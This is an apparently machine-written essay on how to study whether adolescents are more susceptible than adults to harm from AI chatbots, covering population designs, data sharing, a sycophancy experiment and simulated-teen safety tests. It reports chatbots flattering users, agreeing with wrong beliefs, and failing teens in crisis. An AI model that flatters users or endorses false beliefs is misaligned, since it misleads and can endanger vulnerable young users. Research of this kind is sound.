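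Estimating age from behaviour is also a problem because the behaviour may be related to mental health. A lonely 19-year-old who writes about quarrels with his mother might be given the teenage version, while a confident 16-year-old might not. Researchers should group people by their real birth dates, taken from health or school records, not by the version the company gave them. The teenagers most attached to a chatbot also have the most reason to lie about their age, so a limit could miss the people it would help most.

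Others may switch to another app. A 16-year-old who loses access to her Character.AI companion might do more homework instead, or she might find an app with fewer safeguards. If most teenagers switched, harm would stay the same even if chatbots were dangerous. To find out whether teenagers switch, researchers need records from the whole device, such as those from the parental monitoring app described earlier.

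Losing a companion can itself cause distress, as teenagers' Reddit posts about changed characters suggest, so a limit might increase harm for a few weeks and reduce it later. Researchers should report the first month separately and also follow people who turn 18 and regain access. If the product is harmful, their risk should rise more after they turn 18 than it did for people who turned 18 before the limit.

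A successful limit would show that the product had been harming 17-year-olds, but not that adolescents are more susceptible than adults, because it might have been harming 40-year-olds just as much. The 18-year-olds in this design only provide a comparison over time.

To compare susceptibility, researchers would first have to divide the fall in harm by the fall in heavy use. In the example, 25 fewer visits after a 5-point fall in heavy use works out to about 500 fewer visits per 100,000 people who stopped using the chatbot heavily. They would then need the same figure for adults, perhaps from a model change or the sudden closure of a companion app. They could also compare 13-year-olds with 17-year-olds, because Character.AI's rule removed open-ended chats for both ages on the same date.

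### Which results would count for each answer

In every design, the main result is the effect of a given amount and kind of use at each age, not the total number of cases.

| Result for the same use | Susceptibility of the young |
|---|---|
| Larger rate ratio and more added cases than in adults | Greater |
| Similar on both scales, with narrow margins of error | About equal |
| Smaller rate ratio and fewer added cases than in adults | Lower |
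| Larger on one scale and smaller on the other | Depends on the purpose |
| No clear difference, with wide margins of error | Still unknown |

Researchers could mistake the last result for evidence that the two ages are equally susceptible. Even if the rate ratios for adolescents and adults were identical, 260 cases would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.6 for the ratio between them. The rate ratio for heavy use could still be about 60% higher in adolescents than in adults, or 40% lower. Narrowing the interval to between 0.8 and 1.25 would take about 1,230 cases, or 4.6 million person-years for first episodes of psychosis. Showing that two ages are about equally susceptible takes much more data than showing that one is twice as susceptible as the other.

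The answer may also differ by harm, and between 12-year-olds, 16-year-olds and 21-year-olds, so researchers should report each harm and age group separately.

Agreement between designs would be more convincing than one very large study. An unmeasured family problem could distort the results of a cohort study but not those of a study of a model change. Press coverage could distort a study of a model change but would have less effect on a study comparing different weeks for the same person. If all three designs found a larger effect in adolescents, a single shared error would be an unlikely explanation.

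### The data companies would have to share

Companies could supply person-years faster than any university. Mills Rodrigo reports that ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, who together accumulate a million person-years in about ten hours. But the companies lack a reliable diagnosis for each user, so someone has to link their data to health records.

In an article on missing AI data, the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the Raine family's lawyers, lists what researchers need: transcripts that follow the same anonymous user across sessions, information about features such as memory, and links to demographics and health scores. A comparison of ages also requires:

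- each user's age, and whether it came from a declaration, an estimate or a document
- the model and the age version behind each reply
- the exact dates on which each user gained or lost a feature
- the number of accounts the company moved between the adult and teenage versions
- the same data for heavy users who showed no sign of harm

The group gives three examples of data sharing from other fields. Controlled-access genetic archives, such as the European Genome-phenome Archive, share data with researchers only under strict consent terms. UK Biobank follows half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers study their data, but it recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a study with the same age range would include no adolescents. In the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System, hospitals and insurers keep the data themselves and send back only the answers to researchers' questions.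 A similar system for chatbots could report how many 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds with two hours of daily use went to hospital each month, without sharing their conversations.

Such a system would depend on trust, which the Character.AI bankruptcy may have damaged. Harrison Dupré reports that by late November, 42 attorneys general had moved to block a sale that included users' chat histories. Families who have just learned that a company can sell a child's conversations may be reluctant to share such conversations with a university, even one with much stricter rules.

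Companies could make a modest start by regularly publishing counts of users who show signs of a crisis. McBain and colleagues, quoted in Epocrates (2026), argue that standardised reporting would help outsiders monitor changes as models and policies evolve. OpenAI already estimates how many of its weekly users show such signs. If it broke those estimates down by age, hours of use and model, researchers could at least see whether the signs are more common in adolescents than in adults who use ChatGPT equally heavily.

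## Experiments that could test susceptibility by age

In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same kind of chatbot conversation for the same length of time, whereas in a population study they have to find people of different ages who already use chatbots in the same way. Experimenters randomly assign each person a version of the chatbot and compare its effect across ages. They can't randomly assign age, so they still have to explain any age difference they find.

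### What researchers may vary with minors

Nobody may assign a child or an adult to a serious risk of delusion or suicide. That rules out the most direct experiment, in which a chatbot endorses people's false beliefs about themselves for weeks. Researchers can instead vary milder features:

- how warm the chatbot sounds
- how readily it agrees with the user on a harmless question
- whether, and in what words, it reminds the user that it is not a person
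- whether it suggests talking to someone, such as a parent

Companies already have to choose settings for these features. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that product teams asked how human a chatbot's persona should be and how often it should remind users that it is not a person. An experiment that compares two ordinary settings for half an hour adds little to the risks a teenager already faces.

Experiments need to vary a chatbot's warmth separately from how much it agrees with users, because training a model to sound warmer can also make it more agreeable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. If teenagers believed more wrong answers from a warm chatbot than from a plain one, either the tone or the extra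 agreement could be responsible. Researchers can separate the two by testing four versions of a chatbot: warm and agreeable, warm and neutral, plain and agreeable, and plain and neutral.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human also need testing. In *Ask the expert*, Higley (2026) interviewed Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University. She sees no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment, because many attached users already know that the chatbot is not human. She also fears that a reminder could distress someone who has no other companion. A cautious trial would begin with people who are not isolated. It would compare different wordings, since some states require reminders.

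The topic of conversation also affects the risk. Adults discussed real quarrels with a chatbot in the study by Cheng and colleagues, but a puzzle would be a better topic for a 12-year-old, who could lose a friend if the chatbot agreed with her about a quarrel.

### A design with four age groups

Suppose researchers recruit people aged 11 to 13, 14 to 17, 18 to 25 and 30 to 50. Half of each group gets an agreeable chatbot and half a neutral one. All participants do a puzzle similar to, but simpler than, the number task that Batista and Griffiths gave to adults. They see pictures of imaginary seeds, some of which glow, and try to work out why. The examples suggest that blue seeds glow, but the real cause is the number of spots.

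1. The participant looks at eight seeds, chooses a rule and rates their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
2. The participant discusses the rule with the chatbot for six exchanges. Both versions describe the same seeds. The agreeable one also praises the rule and says it is right, while the neutral one gives no verdict.
3. The participant rates their confidence again.
4. The participant either submits the answer or waits 20 seconds to check it against another seed.
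5. Everyone sees a blue seed that does not glow, reads an explanation and answers again.

The last step comes closest to testing for something like a delusion because it measures resistance to correction, whereas a rise in confidence alone is ordinary persuasion.

Both versions describe the same seeds so that skill at weighing evidence doesn't affect the comparison. The design therefore doesn't test the effect of the choice of examples, which did more harm than praise did in the adult experiment. A follow-up could vary the examples as well.

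Researchers would also have to build the neutral version themselves, because an ordinary chatbot may already be too agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with an objective chatbot and in 3.6% of those with the baseline version.

The table shows two possible results for people who chose the colour rule. The numbers are invented and give average confidence in the wrong answer after the conversation.

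| Age | Neutral chatbot | Agreeable chatbot, if its effect is the same at every age | Agreeable chatbot, if it affects the young more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | 60 | 70 (+10) | 80 (+20) |
| 14 to 17 | 55 | 65 (+10) | 70 (+15) |
| 18 to 25 | 50 | 60 (+10) | 60 (+10) |
| 30 to 50 | 45 | 55 (+10) | 55 (+10) |

In both cases, the youngest participants end up most confident in the wrong answer. A study with no neutral group would therefore call them more susceptible either way. In the middle column they are simply worse at the puzzle, and agreement adds 10 points at every age. Only the last column shows greater susceptibility. The measure that matters is the difference between the two effects:

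(80 − 60) − (55 − 45) = 10 points.

If confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two ages with 80% power takes

4 × 25² × 2.8² / 10² = 196 people

in each of the eight groups, or about 1,570 in total. A 5-point difference would take four times as many. Even that is far fewer than a comparison of first episodes of psychosis would need, because every participant produces a result.

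### Evidence that influence declines with age

One experiment has already measured people's opinions separately from their response to influence. Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum, aged 8 to 59, how risky various activities were, such as crossing a street while texting. Participants then saw a random rating, presented as coming from a group of teenagers or adults, and rated the activity again.

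| Age | First rating of the risk (0 to 10) | How far they moved towards the other rating |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | 6.20 | 33% |
| 12 to 14 | 5.57 | 27% |
| 15 to 18 | 5.18 | 18% |
| 19 to 25 | 5.12 | 12% |
| 26 to 59 | 5.51 | 7% |

The first ratings show no steady trend with age, but the influence of other people's ratings falls with each step up in age. On some trials, participants saw their own earlier rating instead, which let the researchers check how much answers drifted without others' influence.

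This is good evidence that younger people are easier to sway, but they were swayed by people who disagreed with them rather than by a program that agreed. A child who readily adopts other people's views might become more confident after a chatbot's praise and also give up the wrong answer faster when corrected. The seed experiment needs to measure both outcomes because such a child would be more susceptible on the first and less susceptible on the second.

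The result can also depend on the material. In *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, a later experiment with 590 people, Knoll, Leung and colleagues (2017) found that younger participants followed teenagers more than adults only when the teenagers thought an activity was riskier than the participants did. A test with several different puzzles would therefore be more reliable than a test with one.

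### Measuring the same thing at every age

If children have trouble reading the task, an age difference in the results may reflect reading ability rather than susceptibility. Knoll's team presented each situation both on screen and aloud, which would help here too. The confidence scale also needs checking, because "80 out of 100" may not mean the same to an 11-year-old as to an adult. Researchers could ask all participants how sure they are of drawing a red marble from a bag of eight red and two blue ones, and give more practice to anyone whose answer is far from 80.

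The puzzle must also leave room for confidence to rise. If 11-year-olds are already 95% confident after talking to the neutral chatbot, agreement can add only five percentage points. The puzzle would also be unsuitable if 80% of children but only 20% of adults chose the colour rule, because those few adults would be unusual. Researchers should use pilot tests to look for puzzles that mislead most people of every age to about the same degree.

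Willingness to check an answer is harder to compare across ages. A child may ask for another seed because the game is fun, while an adult may skip it to finish sooner. Comparing each age group with people of the same age who used the neutral chatbot removes the effect of these motives only if they change checking by the same amount with both chatbots.

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) show how the setting can complicate a comparison between age groups. They asked 43 children aged 7 to 9 and 60 adults to match the lengths of lines, either alone or after three small robots had answered. The robots were wrong on 12 of the 18 trials. On those trials, children who answered after the robots did worse than children working alone. They did no worse when the robots were right, so the robots were not merely distracting them. Adults did not follow the robots.

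But the children took what the researchers called an "eye test" at school, while the adults came to a university laboratory, and the team analysed the two age groups as separate experiments. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) later found in *Adults still can't resist* that adults did conform when a single robot was part of a group. The adults' apparent resistance may therefore have depended on the set-up. All ages should do the seed task in the same kind of room with the same instructions.

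Because the seeds are imaginary, no participant will already know about them, but familiarity with AI will still differ by age. Researchers should measure that familiarity with a short quiz and a record of use rather than self-ratings. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu and Wang, 2025) found in interviews that Chinese middle-school students tended to overestimate their AI literacy. Researchers can then assign the two chatbots separately within the groups of frequent and occasional users, so that each chatbot gets the same mix of both.

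If 12-year-olds are easier to mislead because they know less about chatbots, adjusting the results for familiarity removes part of the susceptibility the study is meant to measure. A good report would therefore give both the unadjusted result, which shows whether 12-year-olds currently respond more strongly, and the adjusted result, which suggests whether teaching them about AI might close the gap.

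### Whether a puzzle can predict illness

Confidence about glowing seeds is a proxy outcome, a quick measurement used in place of outcomes that are too rare or dangerous to study directly. It may not predict psychosis or suicide, because the puzzle takes minutes and participants care little about the answer, while a delusional spiral can last for weeks and involve a belief that matters greatly to the user.

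The age at which psychosis usually begins is also evidence against a simple link. In the museum experiment, children aged 8 to 11 were influenced the most, but psychosis is very rare at that age. Being easy to sway therefore can't be the main factor in who becomes psychotic, though it could still matter in someone who is already vulnerable.

Researchers could begin by repeating the task after a month. If people's first and second scores are barely related, the task can't predict anything about an individual. Researchers could then follow the participants, but at the average adult rate, only about one in 1,570 people would have a first episode of psychosis within three years. It would be more practical to test whether the scores predict something more common, such as dependence on a chatbot, or to recruit people who already have mild psychotic symptoms.

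Researchers could also give the task to people who have recovered from a first episode of psychosis and to similar people who have never had one. If agreement raised confidence more in those who had been ill, or made correction less effective, the task would look more relevant to psychosis, although the illness or its treatment could also have caused the difference. Because few people under 18 have had a first episode, such a study could support using the task in young adults but would provide little evidence about 12-year-olds, whose scores might be unrelated to their risk of psychosis.

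Experiments on suicide risk need a different proxy, such as whether a teenager contacts someone after a chatbot suggests it, because a puzzle can't show what he would do in a crisis. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no study that had followed young people to see how chatbots affect their suicide risk or their willingness to seek help. They also cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one.

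Zuromski and colleagues propose following adolescents at high risk, for example after a hospital stay. Participants would answer brief surveys several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and who they had turned to for support. They could use a chatbot run by the researchers, which would store the conversations. Researchers could add an experiment to this plan by randomly varying how the chatbot suggests contacting a parent or therapist, while keeping full crisis support for everyone. Including adults would show whether the same wording works equally well for adolescents and adults.

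### Tests with simulated minors

To avoid putting children at risk, some researchers have an adult or a program play the child. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expanded 106 clinician-written scenarios into 983 versions, in which the teenager might accept help, refuse it or argue. A language model played the teenager, aged 13 to 17, in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Another model graded the chatbots on 22 safety criteria.

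The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time, but only 24.9% of the time when added instructions told them that the user was a teenager and how to respond safely. Failures on emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

The overall rates are close to a worst case, because a chatbot counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of the scenario. When Mock and colleagues compared teenagers who accepted help with those who declined it, the failure rates without the added instructions were only 19.9% and 23.7%. The instructions also combined the user's age with safety rules, so the test can't show whether including the age alone would have been enough.

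In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) instead had a human researcher pose as a teenager in crisis in 75 conversations with 25 chatbots. Two paediatricians, who did not know which chatbot they were reading, judged the response appropriate in 25 of 30 conversations with general assistants but only 10 of 45 with companion chatbots.

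These tests measure exposure, meaning how products treat someone who appears to be young, but they can't show how a young person would respond. Brewster and colleagues did not need ethical review because their study had no human participants. A simulated child's reactions come from the researchers' instructions and the model's training. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025), the instructions for the child include "You trust everything it says." If the simulated child then accepts bad advice, the result is not evidence of how real children would respond. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) likewise tells a model to sound curious, confused or persistent where appropriate.

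Clinicians rated samples of the SAFE-Teen conversations as realistic, but no adolescents checked them. Even if a program writes like a 15-year-old, its stated views may not change as a 15-year-old's would. Simulated teenagers are still useful for checking an experiment's chatbots before any child uses them.

### Consent, stopping rules and debriefing

American rules for federally funded health research require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement (assent), even when the risk is minimal (eCFR's *Research not involving greater than minimal risk*). One parent's permission can be enough for minimal-risk research, but riskier research that offers the child no direct benefit normally requires permission from both parents (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). The seed puzzle would probably count as minimal risk, but a month with an affectionate AI companion might not.

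An 11-year-old must be able to refuse to take part even if her mother has said yes, and to stop later without losing her payment. A separate assent form, like the one Kim and colleagues used, makes that choice clearer.

Fully informed consent is difficult because telling participants that the chatbot will praise wrong answers would spoil the task. The ethics committee for the museum experiment approved a similar minor deception about where the ratings came from. Researchers could explain everything to parents in advance and ask them not to tell the child. A general warning that the chatbot can be wrong might weaken the effect, so any such warning should be the same at every age.

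The researchers should set stopping rules before they begin. A session should end if the participant asks to stop, becomes distressed or mentions self-harm. If the participant mentions self-harm, a trained person should take over and follow a plan that the parent and child already know, including what the parent will be told. An independent group should be able to pause the whole study, for example if more than 2% of the children become distressed. A trial lasting several weeks would also need limits on lost sleep and hours of use.

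Ending sessions early can bias the comparison between ages if researchers do it more readily for children than for adults. The children would then have less exposure, and those who reacted most strongly might be missing from the results. Researchers should therefore analyze all participants in the groups they were assigned to and report how many sessions ended early at each age.

Researchers should debrief the children immediately after the experiment. Vollmer and colleagues told the children that the robots had been trying to "trick" them. In the seed experiment, researchers would give the right answer, explain that they had told the chatbot to agree, and add that the puzzle misleads most people, so that no child feels stupid. They should also ask the children about the puzzle again a week later. If some have gone back to the colour rule, the correction did not last and those children need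 a better explanation.
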